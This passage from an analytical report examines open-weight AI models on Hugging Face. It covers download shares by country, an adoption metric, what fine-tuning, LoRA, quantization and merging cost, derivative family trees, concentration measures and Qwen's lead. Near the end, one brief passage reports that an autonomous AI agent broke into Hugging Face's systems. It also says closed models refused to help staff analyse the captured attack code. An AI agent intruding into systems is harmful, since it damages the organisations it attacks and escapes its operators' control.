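**The period.** Lambert and Brand's 56% is a running total since November 2023. China had 97 million of 339 million downloads in March 2025, or 29%, and 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion a year later. Its share of the downloads added during that year was

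(1,150 − 97) ÷ (2,040 − 339) = 62%

The same source therefore gives a share of 29%, 56% or 62%, depending on the dates. The ATOM Report's 56% matches the adjusted dashboard figure partly by chance, because the fairer comparison, over roughly one year, is 62% against the report's 56%.

Restricting the count to language models probably raises China's share. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, text generators received only 20% of downloads in 2025, while image generators and models that classify or embed text each received 23%. Many of the best-known models in those last two groups, such as Stable Diffusion and Google's BERT, are American or European. The ATOM Report's lack of an age limit lowers China's share, because it includes downloads of older Llama models.

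**Credit for derivatives.** China's 17.1% would also rise if the paper's table credited downloads of derivatives to the builders of their base models, though nobody has published by how much. The 16.4% held by lmstudio-community would go to the builders of the models it repackages. If half of those downloads were of Chinese models, for example, China's share would reach about 25%.

Hugging Face's 41% is the hardest share to interpret because the company's report gives the period only as "the past year" and does not explain how it counted downloads. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a short summary of the report, gives the dates in the table and an American share of 36.5%. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, an earlier post with a similarly named chart, refers to models less than a year old, so the 41% probably does too.

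The two national shares leave 22.5% for everyone else. The paper's table gives almost the same split if publishers with no country are excluded: 40% for China, 37% for the United States and 22% for other countries. Hugging Face may have excluded them too, using deduplicated data. But its remaining 22.5% could also include individuals and online groups, as does the dashboard's 28% for everyone outside China and the United States. The 41% is therefore no better for comparisons than the other figures, even though it comes from the platform itself.

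Lambert and Brand's data are the most relevant for judging which country's language models people are now adopting, though they include repeated downloads. The paper's 17.1% instead measures who publishes the files that people download. It is a poor measure of reliance on Chinese technology because it leaves out Chinese models that others have repackaged. China's lead over the United States in that table is only 1.3 points, so reassigning a single large publisher could reverse it.

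These figures are easy to misread when quoted without their definitions. The Decoder put the dashboard's 44% next to the paper's finding that DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads. The 14% is part of the paper's 17.1%, which leaves about 3% for other Chinese developers. Subtracting it from the dashboard's 44% would wrongly give them 30%. In summer 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still giving 41% as the share "over the past year", according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, although the period it covered had ended in February.

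### Comparing models of different sizes and ages

Raw totals are also a poor way to compare individual models. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and more common in automated tests. An older model has also had more time to accumulate downloads. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) adjusts for both:

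RAM = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among models in the same size class b at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model in its class at that age.

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release in February 2026. The tenth-placed model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had 500,000 at the same age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8, the ratio of the two. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days. Large American models can therefore stand out among models of similar size even while Qwen dominates total downloads.

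Lambert and Brand use the tenth place instead of the average because a few models have extreme download counts. One very popular small model can raise the average for small models to about ten times the median.

The metric removes some of the bias towards small models but not the noise in the counts, since it uses the same undeduplicated downloads. It also compares models at the same age. Downloads of the tracked models grew sixfold in a year, so a 2026 release has an advantage over a 2024 model that launched when downloads were much lower. The size classes are based on total parameters, so DeepSeek-R1 counts as a model of 671 billion parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs less computation than would be expected for a model in its class.

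Small models lead in total downloads partly because developers release so many of them. Hugging Face used the RAM data to compare the typical top-ten model in different size classes, and found that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion.

### From "economic power" to "usage share"

In the November 2025 preprint, Longpre and colleagues called their main finding "a fundamental rebalancing of economic power". In a later version, submitted to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they call it a rebalancing of "usage share" and replace "market share" and "market power" in much of the text. They still put China's share at 17.1%, but they base a narrower claim on it.

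The earlier wording suggested a comparison with ordinary markets, especially as the paper uses the concentration measures that competition authorities apply to sales. A company with most of the sales in a market may be able to raise its prices, but Alibaba earns nothing directly when someone downloads Qwen, and it cannot start charging for a copy already on someone else's computer. Downloads can still show whose models attract attention and reuse, and Longpre and colleagues interpret them that way in the later version. They now caution against treating national shares as measures of "geopolitical strength, commercial value, or downstream social impact".

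That caution also applies to *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, where Kaffee and Longpre (2025), who co-wrote the study, first presented the work in December 2025. It offered the download data to policymakers as evidence of how people adopt AI and build it into products. The data show which files people requested from one website, but not which models ended up in products or who profited from them.

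## Who adapts open models, and what does adapting take?

Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on a modest dataset takes a few chip-hours, while training the same model from scratch takes about half a million. Because fine-tuning takes so little compute, individuals and small groups can take part. In 2025, unaffiliated users' uploads accounted for 39% of downloads on Hugging Face. Companies' uploads accounted for 37%, down from about 70% before 2022. These shares measure whose files people download, not how many people adapt models.

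### The cost of a small fine-tune

The rule of about six operations per parameter per token holds for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, it gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels, takes

6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

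The fine-tuning takes 150,000 times less compute than the original training. Both involve the same number of parameters, so the ratio depends only on the amount of text. If an H100 runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed and rents for $2 an hour, the fine-tuning takes 3.4 chip-hours and costs about $7, while the original training takes about 505,000 chip-hours and costs about $1 million.

Some adaptations cost much more. A company that trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of medical text uses 1,000 times as much computation as in the example. The builder used only 150 times as much as that company. The $7 also excludes the cost of collecting the data and of failed runs.

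### How the methods work

For many downstream developers, memory is a tighter limit than computation. The table gives approximate requirements for an eight-billion-parameter model, which takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The training figures exclude memory for temporary results, which grows with the length of the examples.

| Method | What changes | Memory | Hardware |
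|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All 8 billion parameters | 128 GB | Two or more H100s |
| LoRA | About 42 million added parameters | 17 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
| LoRA on a 4-bit copy | The same added parameters | 5 GB | One 8–12 GB graphics card |
| Quantization to 4 bits | The precision of the parameters | A few GB, one layer at a time | Ordinary computer; some methods need a graphics card |
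| Merging two models | All parameters, by averaging | A few GB, one layer at a time | Ordinary computer with about 50 GB of free disk space |
| Format conversion | The layout of the file | A few GB | Ordinary computer |

Full fine-tuning runs the model on many examples, repeatedly adjusting every parameter slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. With common settings, it keeps 16 bytes in memory for each parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the direction of the change, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that steady the updates. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on one H100. A trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, so few downstream developers could fully fine-tune it even though anyone may download its weights.

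Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of training an adapter. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the model then uses

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, W contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Across all the main matrices of Llama 3.1-8B, this comes to about 42 million trainable parameters. The software needs the extra bytes for directions and averages only for those, which is where the memory saving comes from.

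The saving in computation is smaller. Of the six operations per parameter and token, two produce the output, two carry the error back through the layers and two calculate how the parameter should change. LoRA skips only the last two for the frozen parameters, so it still needs about four. The finished adapter is also much smaller than the full model, at about 84 megabytes instead of 16 GB, so hobbyists can easily swap adapters. But its small size limits how much it can change the model, so LoRA suits a new style or a narrow task better than a large body of new knowledge.

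The simplest form of quantization involves no training. The software divides the parameters into blocks of, say, 32, and stores one scale for each block and a small whole number for each parameter. Suppose the largest parameter in a block is 0.14 and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. The scale is then 0.02, and a parameter of 0.053 becomes 3, which the model later reads as 0.06. This introduces rounding error, but the file needs only about 4.5 bits per parameter, including the scales. More careful methods first run sample text through the model to find the parameters that matter most, and round those less coarsely.

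This makes some large models usable at home. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, ran the 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. The model would need 250 GB at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 70 GB at 4.5 bits. It uses only 6 billion parameters for each token, which keeps it reasonably fast. Willison did not have to quantize the model himself because a group called Unsloth had already published the quantized files.

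Merging combines two or more fine-tuned models into one, most simply by averaging each parameter:

merged W = ½W₁ + ½W₂

Two models can be merged only if they have the same architecture and, normally, the same base model, since otherwise parameters in the same position have unrelated functions. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody can be sure in advance that the merged model will keep the skills of both originals.

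Format conversion rearranges a model's numbers so that other software can read them. GGUF files, for example, work with llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. People who convert a model often quantize it at the same time, so conversions and quantizations are hard to count separately.

The popularity of these methods has changed along with model size. Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models' share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. The share for models made with LoRA and similar methods rose from 6.5% in 2024 to 8.8% in 2025, while the share for merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3%. These figures come from the sample of 2,875 popular models, so they leave out the many adapters that only a few people use.

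### Whose uploads people download

Longpre and colleagues also divided downloads by type of developer:

| Type of developer | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

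About three-quarters of the decline in the companies' share came in 2023, soon after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thousands of hobbyists trained LoRA adapters and other add-ons that gave it particular artistic styles. The unaffiliated users' share has changed little since 2024. Community groups, which are mostly volunteer teams working online, gained share when companies lost it in 2025.

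Many popular uploads are copies of existing models, repackaged to be easier to run. The group lmstudio-community prepares models for LM Studio, a desktop program for running them. Comfy does the same for ComfyUI, which people use to generate images and video, and mlx-community converts models for Apple computers. Longpre and colleagues report that the three groups account for over 22% of downloads of models from the latest year, and the shares in their table add up to 24.4%. They compare these repackagers to cloud providers because both turn a builder's model into something other people can use.

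Builders leave much of this work to others. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published 54.

A repackaged copy can also become the starting point for further adaptation. According to a passage from the August report quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, behind Qwen and Google. The same passage implies that Meta has about 58,000 derivatives, so Unsloth must have more. Unsloth publishes fine-tuning software and quantized, ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, but builds no base models of this kind itself. A downstream developer who starts from one of its copies may list Unsloth as the parent.

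Companies do most of the adapting of the very largest models, as the memory requirements would suggest. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news report on the August survey, says that Nvidia and AMD published the most new models in the first seven months of 2026, with more than 200 each. Many were versions optimised for the companies' own chips. Most American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters released in that period were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese ones. AMD released many such conversions but no base model of its own at that size.

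### Why download shares are not a headcount

Hugging Face's March report described the change from 70% to 37% as a fall in industry's share of "overall development", but the figures are shares of downloads, and one popular file can have more downloads than thousands of obscure ones combined. In Longpre and colleagues' data, two unaffiliated users, Bingsu and lllyasviel, account for 5.3% and 4.7% of all downloads since 2020. Together they make up about a quarter of the 38.7% that went to unaffiliated users over the whole period. Bingsu's share comes almost entirely from two uploads. One, adetailer, holds small detection models that an add-on for Stable Diffusion uses to find and retouch faces. The other, yolo-world-mirror, seems from its name to be a copy of somebody else's model.

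People who download models may not adapt them either. Someone who picks a quantized model from the menu in LM Studio adds to lmstudio-community's download total just by using the model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records and keeps the result private may add only one download to the builder's total and not appear in any count of derivatives. The number of people who adapt models could therefore rise while the share of downloads going to individuals fell, or the other way round. Hugging Face reported 13 million users in 2025, but that figure includes people who have never published a model.

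### What typical model sizes imply about hardware

The average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. At 16 bits, a model of the median 2025 size takes up 0.8 GB and runs on almost any laptop. Fully fine-tuning it needs about 6.5 GB of memory, which fits on a gaming card. A model of the average 2025 size takes up 42 GB, and fully fine-tuning it needs about 333 GB, or five H100s.

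Very few downloads are of models near the average size, because a handful of enormous models produce it. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each, drew 3.8% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. On their own they would contribute

0.038 × 671 billion ≈ 25 billion

to the average for that group. This is more than the whole of the reported mean, which covers a slightly different set of downloads. The rise in the mean could thus come largely from two models by one company, and it is poor evidence that downstream developers in general have acquired better hardware.

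Longpre and colleagues infer from the median that most of the community has gained only modestly in computing power, while a minority can run models with many billions of parameters. This is plausible, but people also choose small models when the task doesn't need a larger one. Models with a few hundred million parameters are good enough for search, tagging and document processing, and they also suit automated tests. The median shows that most downloads are of models that ordinary computers can run, but it doesn't show that the people downloading them couldn't run larger ones.

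Only 23.6% of models state their parameter count in a standard form, so Longpre and colleagues estimated most of the others from file size. A 4-bit file is about a quarter as large as the original, so this method may underestimate the parameter counts of some quantized models. The August data are consistent with the median, though. Among models that declare their size, those below 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion have about 1%, according to theCUBE Research.

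### Uploads and projects as measures of breadth

Counts of new models come closer to measuring how much adapting goes on. Stanford HAI's quarterly figures add up to about 321,000 uploads to Hugging Face in 2023, 751,000 in 2024 and 1.18 million in 2025. Growth may have slowed since then. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. That is about 76,000 a month, compared with an average of 98,000 uploads a month in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable because deletions reduce the 2026 one, but they show no sign of continued acceleration. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

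Most of these models are rarely downloaded. Hugging Face's August survey found that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. A year earlier, Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models above the same threshold. Deleted models are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the two counts probably define a download differently. The 85.6% should not be read as evidence that interest in the typical model collapsed after March, when Hugging Face put the share at "approximately half".

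Stanford HAI's other measure of breadth is the number of AI projects on GitHub, which rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025 and grew 23.7% in the last year. Only 206,880, or 3.7%, have at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Most of the rest are personal or experimental. American projects made up 31.7% of those with at least ten stars, down from nearly 80% in 2011, but they have 43% of that group's stars. The count misses Chinese developers who use domestic sites such as Gitee.

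A program can count as an AI project whether it sends requests to a closed model or fine-tunes an open one, so the 5.6 million figure measures interest in building with AI. It doesn't reliably show how many people modify models.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the labels of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to find out which were adapted from which others. Uploaders can name the model they started from and say whether they fine-tuned it, trained an adapter for it, quantized it or merged it with another. Linking each model to its parent produces family trees.

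IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family tree, with 147 models. The base model has 18 direct derivatives, of which five are fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, but their descendants bring the tree to five generations. In other trees too, quantized models and adapters seldom have derivatives, and merging is much rarer than the other methods. The model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs.

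Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, equal to about a tenth of the number of models on the site. In 40,922 cases (21%), the parent was itself a fine-tuned version of another model, and in 10,965 cases (6%), so was the grandparent. A few chains run to nearly 40 generations. About four in five fine-tuned models start from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent, probably the builder's own release in most cases.

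These links miss a lot of adaptation because they exist only where the uploader recorded them. A third of the models have no description page. The study also treats each model size in a builder's release as a separate family, so its trees understate how many models go back to the same builder.

Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, contrary to what ordinary inheritance would lead us to expect. They conclude that models change in consistent directions during adaptation. However, they compared the text of the models' labels and description pages, not the weights or the output. Fine-tuning software often fills in those pages, and about 30% of derivatives' pages contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", so part of the resemblance may come from people using the same tools.

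A derivative model's page is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's. It typically lists fewer languages, with a strong shift towards listing only English. Someone who picks a model several adaptations removed from the original will usually know less about it than about the original.

Licences change in about 15% of the recorded links, mostly from stricter terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it restricts some uses. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would explain much of the pattern equally well, since an uploader can choose a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. The new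 licence may breach the original terms either way, so a company that selects a derivative for its permissive licence would have to check the licence of every model it descends from.

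## How concentrated are the base models that others build on?

According to Lambert and Brand, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 69% of new language-model derivatives in February 2026, and their share has been roughly 40% or more since May 2025. Downloads are spread over many more developers than in 2021, although Longpre and colleagues found that concentration began to rise again in 2025. One family can be the base for most new derivatives even when downloads are spread widely, because thousands of people can publish models built on it.

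### How three American companies lost their lead

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face. The 100 largest developers accounted for more than 90%, and American organisations for over 60%. Three-quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or turn it into numbers for search, such as Google's BERT.

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Models of its type rose from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year, and the share from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Longpre and colleagues date the steepest fall in concentration to early 2024, well over a year after the release. Meta and Mistral had released popular language models by then, so Stable Diffusion probably started the change but doesn't account for all of it.

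This dispersal was among publishers. A hobbyist's adapter for Stable Diffusion needs Stable Diffusion to run, so hobbyists who released adapters for new artistic styles increased the number of publishers but not the number of base models.

Longpre and colleagues report that the HHI for nations and developers began "around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021". The two numbers seem to be swapped, and the likely values are 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for nations. A national share above 60% adds more than 0.36 by itself, so the national HHI cannot have been 0.3. The developer HHI cannot have been 0.6 if the three leaders held at most 60%, because even if one company had all of that and a single rival had the other 40%, the index would be only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

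The paper plots later HHI values, and all its Gini coefficients, as curves without printing the numbers. Its list of the ten most downloaded developers is enough to estimate the HHI for the year to August 2025, however. Their squared shares add up to

0.164² + 0.096² + 0.054² + … + 0.022² = 0.046

Everyone outside the top ten shares the remaining 46.6% of downloads, and none of them has more than the tenth developer's 2.2%. Together they can add at most 0.466 × 0.022 = 0.010 to the index, so it lies between 0.046 and 0.057. The same method works for models, and the list of countries is almost complete.

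| Level | HHI in 2021 | HHI, year to August 2025 | Number of equal participants with the same recent HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 0.3 | 0.046–0.057 | 18–22 |
| Nations | About 0.6 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Models | Not stated | 0.002–0.009 | 110–460 |

The national figure leaves out individuals and online groups, which have no country. Counting each of those two categories as a nation would lower it to 0.23. The comparison over time is rough because the recent lists seem to credit whoever published a file, while the 2021 values may credit the builder of the base model. But that difference can't easily explain a fall as large as 0.3 to about 0.05, because adapted models were much less common in 2021.

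### The rise in 2025

All three levels of concentration began to rise in 2025. Longpre and colleagues found the same rise when they counted only models less than six months old, so the result does not depend on their one-year age limit. They attribute the rise to Chinese developers, especially DeepSeek and Qwen.

Repackagers may have contributed more to measured concentration than DeepSeek and Qwen. In the list for the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community's 16.4% share accounts for 0.027 of the developer HHI, while DeepSeek and Qwen together account for 0.011. As the group has grown, more people have got their files from one distributor, but the effect on concentration among builders depends on whose models it repackages.

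Longpre and colleagues credit downloads to the original builder in their charts of developers over time, but this only partly corrects the problem. When a model's page names no parent, the uploader keeps the credit, and lmstudio-community still appears among the leading developers on the corrected chart. The charts therefore probably understate how much people depended on a few builders by 2025.

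### Which family people start from

Counts of derivatives measure that dependence more directly. Lambert and Brand use the base_model field, where Hugging Face uploaders can name a model's parent. They count a derivative if its parent is one of the language models they track and it has more than five lifetime downloads, and they exclude copies in the GGUF and MLX formats.

By this count, three model families have held the lead in just over two years. European models, nearly all from Mistral, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, when Qwen had 1%. Meta's Llama peaked at 44% that August, shortly after the release of Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 came out in September. By February 2026, Qwen's share had climbed to 69%, while Llama's had fallen to 11% and Europe's to 4%.

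The date Qwen took the lead is uncertain. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, but they also say that most of that month's spike was spam their filter missed, and they describe Meta as leading in the second half of 2024.

The 69% may also be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and a new release usually brings a burst of fine-tuning. Lambert and Brand warn that the release may have exaggerated Qwen's lead in downloads that month, and the same could be true of derivatives. They describe May 2025 to March 2026 as fairly stable, with Qwen at 40% or more and growing slowly, and Meta and Google at about 10% each. The HHI for new derivatives is about 0.5 with Qwen at 69%, the same as for two equal families, but would be about 0.2 with Qwen at 40%, the same as for five.

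China's share of new derivatives in February 2026 was 70%, but other Chinese builders, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, accounted for only about one percentage point of that. Model size is a likely reason. According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's August report, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, and models that large are too big for most people to fine-tune. Alibaba and Tencent release models of all sizes.

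Developers who want a very large base model can choose from several Chinese companies but few others. 华尔街见闻 reports that in five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American open model released in the month had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese release of each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4, both with about a trillion parameters, have since widened the choice.

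### Hugging Face's counts for 2026

The August report from Hugging Face found that 1.5% of the site's models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. This sets a minimum for the Gini coefficient. If downloads were equal within the top 1.5% and equal within the rest, the coefficient would be

0.992 − 0.015 = 0.977

and any inequality inside the two groups raises it. The HHI for models is nevertheless close to zero, because 1.5% of 2.96 million is about 44,000 models and no single one has a large share. Almost all uploads go nearly unused, but the ones people do use are numerous.

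The most downloaded models are mostly old as well as small. None of the top 25 came out in 2026, and 13 are dated 2022. Some of those 13 are probably older, since Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022. Only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and likes from users. People and automated programs requested all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model in the top 25 for downloads, 1.55 billion times in seven months. It turns sentences into numbers for search and has 5,156 likes. Qwen3.8-27B gained nearly 19,000 likes within three months of its release in August, according to 凤凰网科技.

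The concentration of downloads is therefore a poor guide to which modern language models people adapt. The August report's derivative counts are more useful. Constellation Research quotes the report's figure of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times the number for Llama alone. Google had 82,506.

Qwen looks less dominant in these totals than among new derivatives, where its share is 69%. Meta has about 58,000 derivatives, and the repackager Unsloth ranks between Google and Meta. If the counts don't overlap, Qwen has at most 43% of the four organizations' combined derivatives, and a smaller share of all derivatives. But some of Unsloth's models are copies of Qwen models, so tracing every derivative back to its original builder would raise Qwen's share.

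Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face as a whole gained about 2,500 models a day over the same period, so Qwen derivatives made up 7% to 8% of the net increase. Most of the difference from 69% must arise because Lambert and Brand count only derivatives of the language models they track, while the site's total also includes image and speech models, test uploads and the many models whose pages name no parent. Qwen is by far the most common choice among people who adapt prominent language models, but most new uploads to the site have no recorded connection to Qwen.

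### Why Alibaba counts twice as many derivatives

In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the number in that month's Hugging Face report. Alibaba did not explain how it counted them.

| Source | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, spring report | March 2026 | More than 113,000 |
| The same report, including every model tagged "Qwen" | March 2026 | More than 200,000 |
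| Hugging Face, summer report | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | More than 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, fall report | November 2026 | More than 170,000 |

A broader definition could explain most of the gap. Hugging Face's narrower count grew by about a third between March and August. If the number of models tagged "Qwen" grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 270,000 by August. Alibaba may also count derivatives on its own site, ModelScope.

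The narrower count is better for comparing Qwen with Meta and Google because Hugging Face publishes figures for all three, but it probably includes conversions as well as fine-tuned models. If so, the 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models would make up 19% of the 151,448. The three Hugging Face reports are at least consistent with each other. The increase from August to November fits a pace of somewhat under 200 a day, so the growth does not seem to depend on any single release.

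### What a derivative inherits

How much of its base model a derivative keeps depends on how it was made. A quantized copy keeps nearly all of the original's knowledge and faults. Fine-tuning can change more, but it usually uses a tiny fraction of the text that the base model was trained on. A factual error, a political slant or a vulnerability to certain attacks is therefore likely to remain unless the new training corrects it.

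Downstream developers also have trouble finding such faults in the training data. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier to 39.8% in 2025. Even the lower figure overstates disclosure, because for a derivative it covers only the data used in the adaptation, and the base model's data could be secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

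Counts of Qwen derivatives measure dependence on Alibaba's decisions better than exposure to a single technical flaw. Qwen is a family of more than 460 models, by Alibaba's count, so one fault would not necessarily affect every derivative. Some faults could affect a whole generation, because models from the same builder often share training data and methods, but others will be specific to one size or version.

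### Licences, updates and tools

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify and sell them. The company cannot revoke that licence for copies people already have, but it can choose different terms for the next model. More than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*, a Chinese news report on the August findings. Hugging Face noted that some recent large releases have tighter terms, as reported in eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*.

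The company that builds a base model also decides which later models to publish. In August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a top-tier model. The full model can interpret images, but the downloadable version handles only text, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. To add image input, a company that built a product on the open version would have to pay for Alibaba's service or find another model. Meta made a larger change in April 2026, when it released its new model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. Llama's users could keep using and modifying the weights they had, but could no longer count on Meta to publish a better version.

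Software support tends to reinforce a popular model family's position. Volunteers convert its models quickly, fine-tuning programs support it early, and other people have already solved the common problems. The August report attributes Qwen's position to its regular releases, range of sizes and licence, and describes the family as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model. But some of the most widely used tools are not tied to one family. The GGUF file format works for models from many builders, and the number of Hugging Face models labelled as GGUF grew by 464% in seven months.

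A developer who switches to another model family has to redo some of the work. An adapter trained for one Qwen model fits only that model's weight matrices, so the developer would have to train a new one. For a small model, this may take only a few dollars of computing. Testing the new version and adjusting the product usually costs more, particularly for a company that has to prove to customers or regulators that its system still works.

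The history of derivatives suggests that most developers can manage the work of switching base models. Mistral lost its lead within months, and Llama lost its lead within about a year. Interconnects, the publication run by Lambert, predicted in January 2026 that Qwen's advantage in downloads would take a year or more to disappear. That is plausible given how many small models Alibaba has released, but the earlier leaders also looked well established at their peaks. New hobby projects can change base models much faster than finished products can, and the monthly shares cover only new derivatives, so they omit a product still running on a Llama model from 2024.

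### Commercial use of Chinese base models

Companies outside China have begun to use Chinese open models too. *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*, an article from late 2025, reports that Airbnb, Perplexity and Nvidia were using Qwen and that Meta was said to be using it to help build a new model. The Chinese carmaker BYD had put Qwen into a dashboard assistant. "Using" a model can mean anything from an internal experiment to a product with millions of customers, so the American examples are better evidence of interest in Qwen than of dependence on it.

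The evidence from 2026 is stronger for published models than for finished products. Most of the large American open-weight releases were adaptations of Chinese models, although AMD and Nvidia use some of these to help sell their chips.

Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model during a security incident that year. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems, and staff wanted to analyse the captured attack code. The AI Wire reports that the closed frontier models they tried refused because of their safety rules. The staff finished the analysis with a quantized copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. They depended on Z.ai for the model's abilities, but Z.ai could not have stopped them from using it or seen the code they gave it.

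## How much of the AI in use runs on open models?

In the latest counts, open-weight models account for 19% to 56% of the tokens that customers send through AI models, but only about 4% to 9% of what they spend. The token shares differ mainly because each count covers a different group of customers. The share of spending is low because open models are much cheaper.

### Tokens, money, organisations and people

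Token counts measure how much text models read and write, while spending figures give more weight to expensive models. Surveys often count organisations, so a company with one small trial can count as much as one that runs every product on open models. Counts of people give more weight to consumer apps such as ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). No index counts everyone who uses open models, including users of DeepSeek's own app and hobbyists running models at home.

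Price links the token share to the share of spending. If open models process a share s of all tokens, at p times the average price of closed models, their share of spending is

s × p ÷ (s × p + 1 − s)

A third of the tokens at a sixth of the price, for example, comes to 8% of the spending.

The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to models from many developers. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, open models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026 but accounted for less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models processed 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of the spending.

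Software agents make token counts an even less reliable guide to how many people use a model. An agent works through a task in many steps and often resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each one. On OpenRouter in October 2026, the average agent request carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's annual study. A company that runs agents on a cheap open model can therefore use more tokens than a large number of people chatting with a closed one.

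### Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion estimate

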